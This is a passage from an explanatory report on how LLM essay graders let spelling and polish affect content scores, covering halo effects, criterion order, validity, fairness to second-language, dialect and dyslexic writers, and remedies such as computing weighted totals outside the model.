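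Some evidence from base models suggests that pretraining may be enough to make spelling matter. The small models that Huang and colleagues studied had no preference training, yet the internal direction for spelling moved their scores more than the direction for argument did. However, the two directions came from different texts, and the study had no tuned versions of the models for comparison. Kucia and colleagues tested only tuned models, and they leave open whether the harsh scores came from training data or from later tuning.

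Elle made a similar comparison with reward models, using reasoning problems instead of essays. With the base version of Llama 8B, the reward was on average 0.41 points higher when the problem was in standard English. After instruction tuning, it was 0.19 points higher when the problem was in African American English. Later training can therefore reverse a preference, not just strengthen it. But the answer was the same in both cases, so the result doesn't show how either model would grade dialect writing.

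Training experiments would provide better evidence because they can change one stage at a time. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on the same preference data. Those built on Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship, and the pretrained models already showed the same difference. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also identifies pretraining as the main source of models' cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning and decisions. Neither study concerns writing quality. A researcher could apply this design to grading by training two copies of one base model, one on comparisons in which the polished answer usually wins and the other on comparisons in which polish makes no difference, and then having both grade the same edited essays.

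None of this would separate familiarity from a learned link between mistakes and weak content, since both can arise in pretraining. Separating them requires edits that change how predictable a text is without changing how many mistakes it has. "Definately" is a common misspelling and "deffinutly" a rare one, so the second should be less predictable to a model. If familiarity drives the grade, essays with rare misspellings should score lower than essays with the same number of common ones, and unusual but correct words should also lower the score. If the model has learned that mistakes signal weak content, the two misspelled versions should score about the same and the unusual words should not affect the score. Raters would have to confirm that both versions are equally easy to read, because rare misspellings can also be harder to decipher.

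## How the score on one criterion affects the others

Even a model that reads plots well and has no taste for polished prose could give plot scores that follow spelling, because of how it writes its scores. Many researchers ask for all the criterion scores in one reply. The model writes them one after another, and each score becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. For three criteria, the probability of a set of scores is

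P(s₁, s₂, s₃ | story) = P(s₁ | story) × P(s₂ | story, s₁) × P(s₃ | story, s₁, s₂)

Suppose a model scores the misspelled lighthouse story from 1 to 6 and replies `{"spelling": 1, "expression": 2, "plot": 3}`. When it scores the plot, its input contains the story, a 1 and a 2. A pupil's marks tend to be similar, so a 5 probably seldom follows a 1 and a 2 in the texts the model learned from. If asked only about the plot, the model might give a 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, an average of 4.9. After the two low scores, it might give a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an average of 3.6. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how a low spelling score could lower the plot score by more than a point.

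If the model scores plot before spelling, misspellings can still affect the plot score, though the spelling score can't, because the model reads the whole story before it writes any score. The misspellings might lower the plot score directly, which is surface leakage. Or the model might form a shared impression, a general judgement of the story that affects every score and may depend on the suspense as much as on the spelling.

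### Earlier scores and the order of the criteria

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four criteria in one reply. Its scores for coherence and for factual consistency, the criterion it scored next, correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the experts rated nearly all the summaries as highly consistent, which left little variation to correlate. The researchers also moved coherence to different places in GPT-3.5's reply. Agreement with the experts fell slightly, from 0.400 when coherence came first to 0.368 when it came last.

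Earlier scores also affect newer models. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition, with the average falling by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the previous score was an overall score, not a score for another criterion. A closer analysis of GPT-4.1 also found that the exact value of the previous score mattered much less than its presence. These results only partly support the explanation, because earlier spelling scores can only make plot scores rise and fall with them if the value matters.

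Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of the criteria affects their scores. Six open-weight models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families scored 96 human-written stories on six criteria, in twelve orders. They also scored summaries on four criteria. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. On the stories, the gap between a criterion's best and worst position averaged 0.25 to 0.45 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model, and the largest single gap was 0.77.

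Order therefore matters, but the test doesn't show that scores drift towards the ones before them, because a model that became stricter towards the end of its reply would produce the same result. None of the six story criteria concerned spelling or grammar, so it is also unclear whether a plot score is lower when it follows a spelling score. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the verdict on one rubric item depends on which other items are in the same request.

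The problem could also affect systems built for essay scoring. *Autoregressive Score Generation for Multi-trait Essay Scoring* (2024) trained a model to write all the criterion scores as one text, and *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) still uses a fixed order for the scores.

### Severity and halo in twelve models

The largest study of halo effects in LLM essay graders is Sunkavalli's audit of 12 models on 2,377 essays, made up of 977 practice essays for the Brazilian ENEM exam and 1,400 American school essays from ASAP. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. For ENEM, each model returned all five competency scores in one short reply, with no room to write out its reasoning first.

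The models differed widely in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would give lower grades to the same essays. On the ASAP essays, the standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among the models as among trained human raters.

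Halo is harder to measure than severity, because good writers really do score well on several criteria. Sunkavalli therefore used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that predicts each score from separate estimates for the essay, the rater and the criterion:

log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability of score level k, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching that level from the one below. θ is the essay's quality, α the grader's severity, δ the difficulty of the competency and ρ an adjustment for the run. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and the grader gives 160 for both, each residual is +40 before standardisation. If a grader's residuals for different competencies tend to rise and fall together across essays, something other than the essays' estimated quality is affecting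 its scores. Sunkavalli's measure of halo is the average correlation between residuals over the ten pairs of competencies.

This average ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models were between 0.15 and 0.22, including the very harsh Sonnet 4.6, so harsh graders weren't necessarily prone to the halo effect.

Sunkavalli first compared these values with those of trained human raters on two ASAP sets. The models' mean of 0.264 exceeded the human average of 0.148 by slightly more than the planned margin of 0.10. But the models had scored Brazilian essays and the humans American ones, using different rubrics, and the human average combined two very different sets of raters. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score the same ASAP essays on the same criteria as the humans, and estimated halo for the models and humans together.

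| Comparison | Models | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and rubrics | 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Same essays, ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On the same essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained humans, and treats the question as unresolved. The second comparison wasn't pre-registered, and it may favour the models. With 11 models and two humans in one analysis, an essay's estimated quality mostly reflects the models' scores. If a human rates a whole essay higher or lower than the models do, that human's residuals will be in the same direction on every criterion, which counts as halo. This would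 explain why the same human raters' halo values rose so much between the two comparisons.

Even when residual halo is low, the models may all let surface features such as spelling affect their scores on other criteria. If every model gives a well-spelled essay a higher argument score, the essay's estimated quality rises too, and little of the bias remains in the residuals.

Sunkavalli also had six of the cheaper models score 125 essays again, with a separate request for each competency. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This is the best evidence that scoring everything in one reply links the scores. The test doesn't show whether the effect came from the scores already written in the reply or from the other criteria in the prompt. The remaining halo must have another source, since no request contained the score for another competency.

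### Why correlated scores don't reveal the cause

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, found signs that a model's general impression of an essay affects its score on each criterion, even when researchers request each score separately. GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B scored 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. The reference scores combined the ratings of twelve consistent human raters. GPT-4.1's overall scores predicted the reference scores for logicality better than its logicality scores did (correlations of 0.921 and 0.810). For Qwen and Llama, the logicality scores were slightly better predictors.

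The human scores help explain this pattern in the models. The reference scores for logicality and overall quality correlated at 0.982, so a grader could match the logicality scores almost perfectly without judging logic separately. The human raters gave their overall scores first, so a halo effect may have contributed to that correlation. Bannò and colleagues consider a halo effect and real correlation between the skills possible explanations for the models' pattern.

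They also tested whether graders could identify which criterion was unusually weak or strong for a particular learner. This is a better test, because a grader can't tell from a general impression that a learner's logic is worse than the rest of their writing. On a scale where guessing scores about 12, GPT-4.1 scored 45 at spotting relatively weak logic, compared with 24 for a single human rater. At spotting relatively strong logic, GPT-4.1 scored 21 and the human rater scored 33. GPT-4.1 therefore separates logic from general quality to some extent.

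Huang and colleagues tested whether their 25 small base models form one impression of an answer that affects every criterion. They took answers that were damaged on one criterion and pushed the model's internal activity along the direction for that criterion or for a different one. If the models handled the criteria separately, the matching direction should have raised the score most, but its advantage was only 0.007 points, less than 2% of the effect. On answers with damaged vocabulary, the spelling direction raised the score more than the vocabulary direction did. When the researchers removed the component that the directions shared, the pushes no longer raised the score.

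In these models, several criteria affect the overall score mostly through one shared signal. But the researchers measured only that score, so the experiment doesn't show that spelling changes a separate score for content. They also can't tell whether the models fail to separate the criteria or have learned to imitate halo effects in human ratings.

### Changing the spelling and watching the other scores

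Misspelling a text and scoring its plot again would show whether spelling affects the plot score, provided the text stays readable. High correlations between criteria can't show this. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran a very similar test on 1,000 short texts, including summaries and paraphrases. They made 18 kinds of edits and had GPT-3.5 score each criterion separately on a five-point scale. Human annotators used a sample to check which criteria each edit should affect. The table shows the average change in GPT-3.5's scores for three of the edits.

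| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | −3.65 | −1.16 | −1.22 | −1.70 |
| Sentences in a different order | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | −2.78 | −2.91 | −3.68 | −3.09 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the coherence score by more than a point, although the annotators agreed that they shouldn't affect it. The model scored each criterion separately, so an earlier spelling score can't have caused this drop. Reordering the sentences, which should affect coherence, lowered the score by only 0.15.

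But the effect was stronger in the other direction. Wrong facts lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, even though the grammar was still correct. GPT-3.5's scores seem to have reflected a general impression of the text, which any serious fault could lower, and wrong facts lowered it more than misspellings did. The overall scores show the same pattern.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting faults relevant to a criterion, but those faults also affected its scores on unrelated criteria more. Telling the models to judge only the given criterion helped slightly and unreliably. These are old models, and the texts were much shorter than school essays. The spelling edit was also heavy, with five misspellings in the 41-word printed example.

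The evidence from longer answers is mixed. Jadhav and colleagues found that language errors lowered essay grades even when the prompt told the model not to penalize them. But misspellings barely affected the system described in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*. Nobody seems to have added misspellings to school stories and measured how a current model's separate plot score changes.

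Such a test could also separate the possible causes. The model would score the plot of the original and misspelled versions twice, once in a separate request and once in the same reply as the spelling score, after that score. If the misspelled version got a lower plot score in the separate request, that would show that the misspellings themselves affect the plot score. A larger drop when the model scores both criteria in one reply would show the additional effect of scoring them together. Giving the model a false spelling score would show how much of that additional effect comes from the written number. The researcher would also have to introduce flaws into the plot and check whether the spelling score changes, to find out whether plot affects spelling scores too.

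When two criteria affect each other's scores, the one with the stronger effect gains weight in the total. Suppose a school adds up plot and spelling scores that are unrelated and vary equally, so that each accounts for half the variance in the totals. If a third of every change in spelling carries over to the plot score, the total becomes plot + 1.33 × spelling, and spelling accounts for 64% of the variance. If a third of every change in plot also carries over to the spelling score, each returns to 50%. In Hu and colleagues' test, about a third of the spelling penalty carried over to the score for non-contradiction, and about three quarters of the penalty for wrong facts carried over to grammaticality. At those rates, spelling would account for only 37% of the variance, so a strong halo effect can also shift weight towards content.

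## What misplaced weight does to the validity and fairness of a grade

Whether spelling has too much weight in a grade depends on what the grade is supposed to show. A school may want misspellings to lower the grade for a story, but if they lower the grade for a history essay, the grade may mislead everyone who relies on it.

### Validity depends on the use

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in 1989 that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a test score and the actions they base on it, rather than a fixed property of the test. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, takes a similar view. Essay grades that are valid for choosing pupils for a spelling course can therefore be invalid for choosing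 the winner of a history prize.

Michael Kane, also a measurement specialist, turned this idea into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score sets out the steps that lead from the pupil's answer to the decision, then looks for evidence for each step. For a history essay, there has to be evidence that the score follows the rubric, that the pupil would probably get a similar score on another essay, and that the score reflects how well the pupil reasons about the past outside the exam. Finally, it has to make sense to act on the score, for example by admitting the pupil to an advanced course.

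Suppose a rubric for history essays doesn't mention spelling, but the grader takes marks off for it anyway. The score becomes a less valid measure of historical reasoning. It may, however, become more consistent across a pupil's essays, because someone who misspells many words in one essay will probably do so in the next.

Messick described two main ways a score can fail to measure its construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ because of something the assessment isn't meant to measure. Construct underrepresentation means the assessment misses part of what it is meant to measure.

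Taking off one point for every ten misspellings measures the construct in a spelling test, but it adds construct-irrelevant variance to the grade of a history essay whose rubric covers only evidence and reasoning. A history exam can also reserve a few marks for spelling, and deductions within those marks are legitimate. If the misspellings also lower the marks for evidence, as they did with the trainee teachers in Switzerland, they again add construct-irrelevant variance.

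Mixtral, an older model, provides an example of construct underrepresentation. In a study described by the University of Georgia, it graded middle-school pupils' science answers, including explanations of what happens to particles when they are heated. If a pupil mentioned a rise in temperature, it tended to credit the pupil with knowing that the particles move faster. Its grades reflected pupils' use of the topic's vocabulary but missed much of their reasoning.

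### How high agreement can hide the fault

In most classes, pupils who spell well also tend to write good content, so a grader can judge the wrong thing and still agree closely with a teacher. In an invented class of 20 pupils who write a history essay, the teacher grades only content, from 1 to 6, and the model grades only spelling on the same scale.

| Pupils | Teacher's grade (content) | Model's grade (spelling) |
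|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Jonas | 5 | 2 |
| Emilia | 2 | 5 |

The model gives 18 of the 20 pupils exactly the teacher's grade. Both sets of grades have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.25, so the squared difference between randomly paired grades would average 4.5. The actual squared differences are 9 for Jonas, 9 for Emilia and 0 for everyone else, which average 0.9. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.9/4.5 = 0.80. This is above both Rangel and Davalos's 0.70 threshold for operational use and the 0.745 they report for human raters, even though none of the model's grades are based on content.

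The result doesn't depend on spelling matching content perfectly for the other 18 pupils. If six of them also had a spelling level one point away from their content level, three above and three below, kappa could still be 0.73. A larger sample wouldn't reveal the problem, because with 2,000 pupils and the same proportions, kappa would again be 0.80 and the model would misgrade 200 pupils by three points.

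Jonas, whose ideas are much better than his spelling, loses three points. Emilia gains three, and the error in her grade is harder to discover because she has no reason to complain. To find such errors, the school would have to look at the grades of pupils like them separately, or edit the spelling in some essays and grade them again.

Real overall grades can hide similar differences. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, a study co-authored by William Kay of Cardiff University found that AI and human overall marks were fairly close on average, but marks on individual criteria differed considerably. Errors on separate criteria can cancel out in the total.

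### The same problem in older systems

Ellis Page, who created Project Essay Grade in the 1960s, acknowledged that it measured substitutes for the qualities he cared about. He called those qualities "trins", short for intrinsic variables, and the things a computer could count "proxes", short for approximations. Word count, for instance, was a prox for fluency. The method worked because proxes and trins were usually correlated, as they are for 18 of the pupils in the example.

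ETS began using its e-rater system in 1999 to score essays for the GMAT, a business school admission test, alongside human raters. E-rater analysed language in much more detail than Page's program, but it still relied on indirect measures of writing quality. Its second version measured development partly by the average length of the essay's discourse elements, such as the thesis and the supporting points.

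For a 2002 paper, *Stumping e-rater*, Powers and colleagues explained to writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to write essays that would get a higher or lower score than they deserved. Two trained human readers scored the same essays for comparison. The experts were better at getting undeserved high scores than undeserved low ones. One expert repeated a few paragraphs dozens of times, and e-rater gave the essay the top score.

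In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built the BABEL generator with a group of students. It turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. Several commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. Almost no pupils write like this, so comparing the programs with human raters on ordinary essays did little to reveal this weakness.

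Newer systems can resist some of these tricks. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* repeats the copying test on a scoring system built with GPT-5 models, which grades short answers about how students would handle workplace and study situations. Duplicating the text had raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale in an earlier study of a system that used an older type of language model. In the GPT-5 system, it lowered scores from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. Adding a sentence that restated the scenario made no difference. But this system's designers trained it on human ratings of personal and professional skills, and deliberately excluded writing quality from what it was meant to measure. An LLM given a general prompt to grade an essay has had neither that training nor that restriction.

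### Second-language writers

A difference in average grades between two groups doesn't prove bias, because one group may have written better essays. A better test compares the grades of writers from each group whose work human raters judged equally good, although it can't detect a bias that the model and the raters share.

The largest recent test of this kind is Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026). Gayed trained Gemma 3 27B on 480 scored essays, then had it grade 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of eleven first languages. The public collection gives human scores only as low, medium or high bands, and the model agreed with these bands at a kappa of 0.702. Within every band, however, it gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher scores than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points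 among low-band essays, 0.33 among medium-band essays and 0.30 among high-band essays.

These gaps matter most near the border between two bands. Among the essays that human raters put in the high band, the model put 86% of the German speakers' there, but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'. Among the essays that human raters put in the low band, it moved 52% of those by speakers of European languages to a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

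Some of this gap may reflect real differences in quality. Human raters put 43% of the European-language essays in the high band and 22% of the East Asian ones, so the European group was probably somewhat better within each band too. If the human scores in each group followed a bell curve that fits these proportions, the European group would be ahead by roughly 0.02 points in the low band, 0.1 in the medium band and 0.2 in the high band. Errors in the human scores would raise these expected gaps a little, because a low-band essay is more likely to have been underrated if it came from the stronger group. Real differences in quality could therefore explain much of the model's gap in the high band, but probably not all of it in the low and medium bands.

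Gayed also ruled out a shortage of training essays as the cause, because the model had seen more essays by Chinese speakers than by any other group in the test and still scored theirs below average for their band. He thinks the model may respond to error patterns, sentence structure or ways of organising an essay that are typical of people who share a first language. The study didn't test which of these matters, so it can't show that spelling or grammar is responsible. The direction of such gaps also varies between systems. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* reports that e-rater tended to inflate the TOEFL scores of some East Asian groups.

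Many teachers have used GPT-4o without training it on scored essays, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) compared its scores with human scores on about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0 and found that its average for each group of pupils was close to the human average. It gave English learners scores 0.34 standard deviations below those of other pupils. The researchers consider that gap too small to matter in practice, and they drew the same conclusion from the human scores.

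This is reassuring about averages, but Burleigh and colleagues point out that GPT-4o also bunched its grades around 3 and 4. That should shrink the gap between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human raters put English learners half a point below other pupils, and that a model's grades spread only 60% as widely as theirs. If the model's grades had no other fault, its gap would be about 0.3 points. A gap of half a point would match the human one and look fair, even though the model had in effect added a penalty of 0.2 points.

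In 2024, two ETS researchers compared GPT-4o with human raters on more than 13,000 essays by American pupils. The model marked Asian American pupils down more than other groups, according to The Hechinger Report. Bunching scores towards the middle may also explain part of this finding. If human raters gave Asian American pupils the highest scores, any grader that bunches scores this way would lower their scores the most.

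*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's bias is related to its ability to recognise non-native writers. GPT-4o guessed from each essay whether English was the pupil's first language, and graded the essay in a separate session. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic. For some topics, its scoring error for non-native writers was significantly larger when it had recognised them as non-native.

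One explanation is that the model treats pupils differently once it has inferred their background. Another is that the essays it recognises as the work of non-native writers are those with the most language errors, and that these errors distort the grade directly. The study can't separate the two. Its samples were also small, with only 26 to 60 essays by non-native writers on each of five of the six topics.

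Prejudice based on a pupil's background can occur even when the language is identical. Education Week (2026) describes an experiment by Stanford researchers in which models wrote feedback on the same text with different descriptions of its writer. Some descriptions led to advice on counterarguments, while describing the writer as an English learner led to corrections of spelling and capital letters. The experiment concerned feedback, not grades, but it suggests that telling a model about a pupil's background so that it can adjust its expectations might also narrow what it assesses.

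### Dialect, mixed languages and dyslexia

A grade can be unfair to a group even if the group's average is right. For *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (2025), Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues told GPT-4o to grade content and ignore language errors. They altered 5,875 essays by American pupils, adding misspellings or replacing English words with Spanish ones, such as "océano" for "ocean". Misspellings lowered the scores most, but they also affected more words than the other edits.

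Among the weakest quarter of the essays, the edits mainly made the scores less predictable. After the researchers replaced 40% of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones, one essay rose from 15 to 60 points out of 100 and another fell from 45 to 0. These were the most extreme cases, but in nearly every condition the scores varied more than when GPT-4o graded the original twice. Such errors cancel out across the class, but that doesn't help a bilingual pupil whose own grade is wrong.

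The evidence on African American English varies with the task. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues took 394 real answers containing grammar such as "They is not the same" and changed one dialect feature in each to standard English. GPT-4o's average score changed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4. This fits the finding by Jadhav and colleagues that informal or non-native wording lowered marks mainly in essays, though changing more than one feature might have had a larger effect.

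Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-4o not to penalise the dialect. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and by 0.26 for the standardised ones, which they take as a possible sign of bias under the first prompt. But the second prompt also dropped the requirement of a "complete explanation or justification" for the top score, and that change alone could have raised the scores of both versions. In earlier essay experiments that they summarise, human raters took off more for African American grammar than for poor writing, and GPT-4 was slightly less biased than the humans. Replacing the teacher with a model could therefore reduce this bias in some classrooms. In tests by Mire and colleagues, however, reward models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American Language than on mainstream ones.

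There seems to be no published comparison of LLM and teacher grades for pupils with dyslexia, even though many of them have ideas well ahead of their spelling and would lose most if a model gave spelling too much weight. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) raises a related concern about young children, who often spell words as they sound. A person can usually work out what they mean, but a model may not recognise the word. Current models are probably better at this than the paper suggests, since the GPT-5 system coped with random errors in up to 30% of characters. However, a model that can read a misspelled word may still take marks off for it. Li and colleagues also call for more research on younger writers, whose vocabulary and writing skills differ from those of the older students in most studies.

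### When a chatbot has polished the text

A pupil can now have a chatbot correct every misspelling, which changes what a spelling score measures. If everyone in a class does this, the spelling scores no longer vary, so their effective weight falls to zero. If only some pupils do it, the scores largely reflect who used a chatbot, and any weight on them rewards access to the tool or willingness to use it.

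Park and Han's *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) shows how many points polish can be worth even when people do the grading. Three students of Korean language and literature scored six essays by school pupils and 24 by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, using a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The LLM essays averaged 71.79 points, 18.35 more than the pupils' average of 53.44.

Spelling norms contributed 4.72 points to the LLM essays' lead over the pupils' essays, and a register suited to the genre contributed 3.47, which together made up 44.7% of the lead. All 72 ratings of the LLM essays for spelling were at the maximum. The pupils scored higher on creative content, by 3.06 points, and on natural Korean phrasing, by 1.18, though the three readers agreed poorly on both of these criteria.

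The LLM essays would still have led by about 10 points without spelling and register, so polish wasn't their only advantage. They also scored about 6 points higher on content as a whole. But the rubric helped them, because half of its points were for expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the national framework that inspired it.

The study used only six pupils' essays, so the exact share could easily differ in another sample. The readers also knew that the set contained LLM essays, had helped write the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from models, and guessed each essay's source while scoring it. The study does show that a rubric can give a large advantage to text that a chatbot has corrected, whoever applies the rubric. It doesn't show that LLM graders overrate polish, because the scores came from humans.

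*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines texts that 90 secondary students in Hong Kong wrote with LLMs. Less proficient students got higher scores and used a wider vocabulary when they had newer models, which may have hidden how well they could write on their own. Yet the more help students took from an LLM, the lower human experts tended to rate their texts. This evidence is limited because the students with older models wrote stories while those with newer ones wrote feature articles, and because weaker writers may have asked for more help.

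### What pupils may learn to optimise

Washback is the effect of a test on teaching and learning. If correcting twelve misspellings raises a grade by a point and repairing the plot doesn't raise it, a pupil with ten minutes left will get a better grade by correcting the spelling. Over a school year, that pupil might become a careful proofreader who seldom rethinks a story. Feedback could strengthen this effect, especially for English learners who, as in the Stanford experiment, get feedback mostly about spelling.

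Pupils could also memorise whatever earns a higher score from a model. In the GPT-5 scoring system, adding one stock sentence about acting respectfully and without judging others raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28. The gain is small, but the sentence fits almost any question and takes no thought.

All of this is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the writing of pupils graded by an LLM over several months with that of pupils graded by teachers. Such a study would have to use new tasks and human raters, since the pupils might otherwise have learned only how to get higher grades from the model.

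### Where the grades count, and the rules

Most research on LLM graders used essays that people had already marked, so the models' scores had no consequences for the writers. The stakes are higher when a teacher copies a chatbot's grade into a report, but such private use leaves little public record. Testing companies are also developing systems for important exams. LanguageCert, for example, is running its own three-phase validation of an automated writing scorer for high-stakes language tests. The work ranges from studying the system's behaviour at large scale to closer checks of precision and fairness.

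In December 2023, Texas introduced an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests, with people rescoring about a quarter of the answers. The state's education agency says the engine isn't generative AI, so its results are weak evidence about LLM graders. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, said in 2024 that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers must manage the systems' risks, examine training data for bias and document their accuracy. Schools that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

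The Act doesn't specify how much spelling may count in a grade, and human oversight may not reveal that a model gives it too much weight. In the class of 20, a teacher who rereads four essays chosen at random has a 63% chance of missing both Jonas's and Emilia's. In that case, the teacher would find that the model had graded all four correctly.

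## Ways to correct the weighting

A teacher who rereads a sample of essays can correct those grades, but all the others keep the model's weighting. To change the weighting, a school can try rewording the prompt, computing the total differently, altering the text the model reads, adjusting the scores to match teachers' scores, or retraining the model. Some of these remedies only change how severely the model grades, so a school has to know whether its problem is severity or weighting.

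### Rewording the instructions

Changing the prompt costs almost nothing, and schools would mostly do it to make a grader less sensitive to spelling or to keep spelling out of the content scores. The results so far are discouraging. The models that Jadhav and colleagues tested penalised informal essays even when explicitly told not to, and the full rubric that Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B mainly changed how severely the model graded.

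One possible reason is that the criteria don't work as independent controls inside a model. *Inside the Scorer* found this even in the seven base models whose scores correlated with human scores at 0.6 or more. If chatbots work the same way, asking one to pay less attention to spelling may also change its scores for other criteria. But training a model to follow instructions might separate the criteria better.

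Rewording the rubric is more promising for correcting harsh grading. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, human raters put 36% of the ELLIPSE scores at the top two levels, while GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each put at most about 4% there. The raters may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention. The researchers suggest giving models example essays for each level and describing good grammar by observable features instead of calling it native-like, but they haven't tested either change.

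### Adding up the scores outside the model

A school can specify in its prompt that plot counts for 70% and spelling for 30%, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will apply those weights. The school can instead ask the model only for a score on each criterion and compute the total itself, which gives it direct control over the weights. Scoring each criterion in a separate request also reduces the halo effect, as Sunkavalli's test showed.

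Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, describe a writing tool that works this way. The user sets a weight w_k for each criterion, in per cent. The model picks a level s_k, and the software computes

overall score = (Σ w_k s_k) / L

where L is the number of levels. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, the overall score is 280/5 = 56 out of 100.

Someone still has to choose sensible weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which every criterion counts equally, and an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem by rewarding the same quality several times. If a school gave the six ELLIPSE criteria equal weights, five sixths of the stated weight would go to language.

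The model also has to score the separate criteria well. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 631 German answers by students of economics and medicine, using 103 criteria for reasoning with evidence. On 91 of these criteria, the best combination of model and prompt could replace one human rater without lowering agreement among the raters. This is encouraging for content scoring, but the best of the 523 combinations they tried will look somewhat better than it is. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that splitting a grade into criteria doesn't always help.

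### A grade recomputed with standardised scores

Fixed weights can still fail if the model spreads its scores much more widely on one criterion than on another. In an invented example, a school wants plot to count for 70% and spelling for 30%, and has a model score 100 reference essays from 1 to 6 on both. The model gives 80 of them a 4 for plot and the other 20 a 5, so its plot scores have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its spelling scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5. The model then scores the two stories about the missed boat.

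| | Lighthouse story | Rowing-boat story |
|---|---|---|
| Plot score | 5 | 4 |
| Spelling score | 1 | 5 |
| Total from raw scores | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3 |
| Plot, standardised | (5 − 4.2) / 0.4 = +2 | (4 − 4.2) / 0.4 = −0.5 |
| Spelling, standardised | (1 − 3) / 1 = −2 | (5 − 3) / 1 = +2 |
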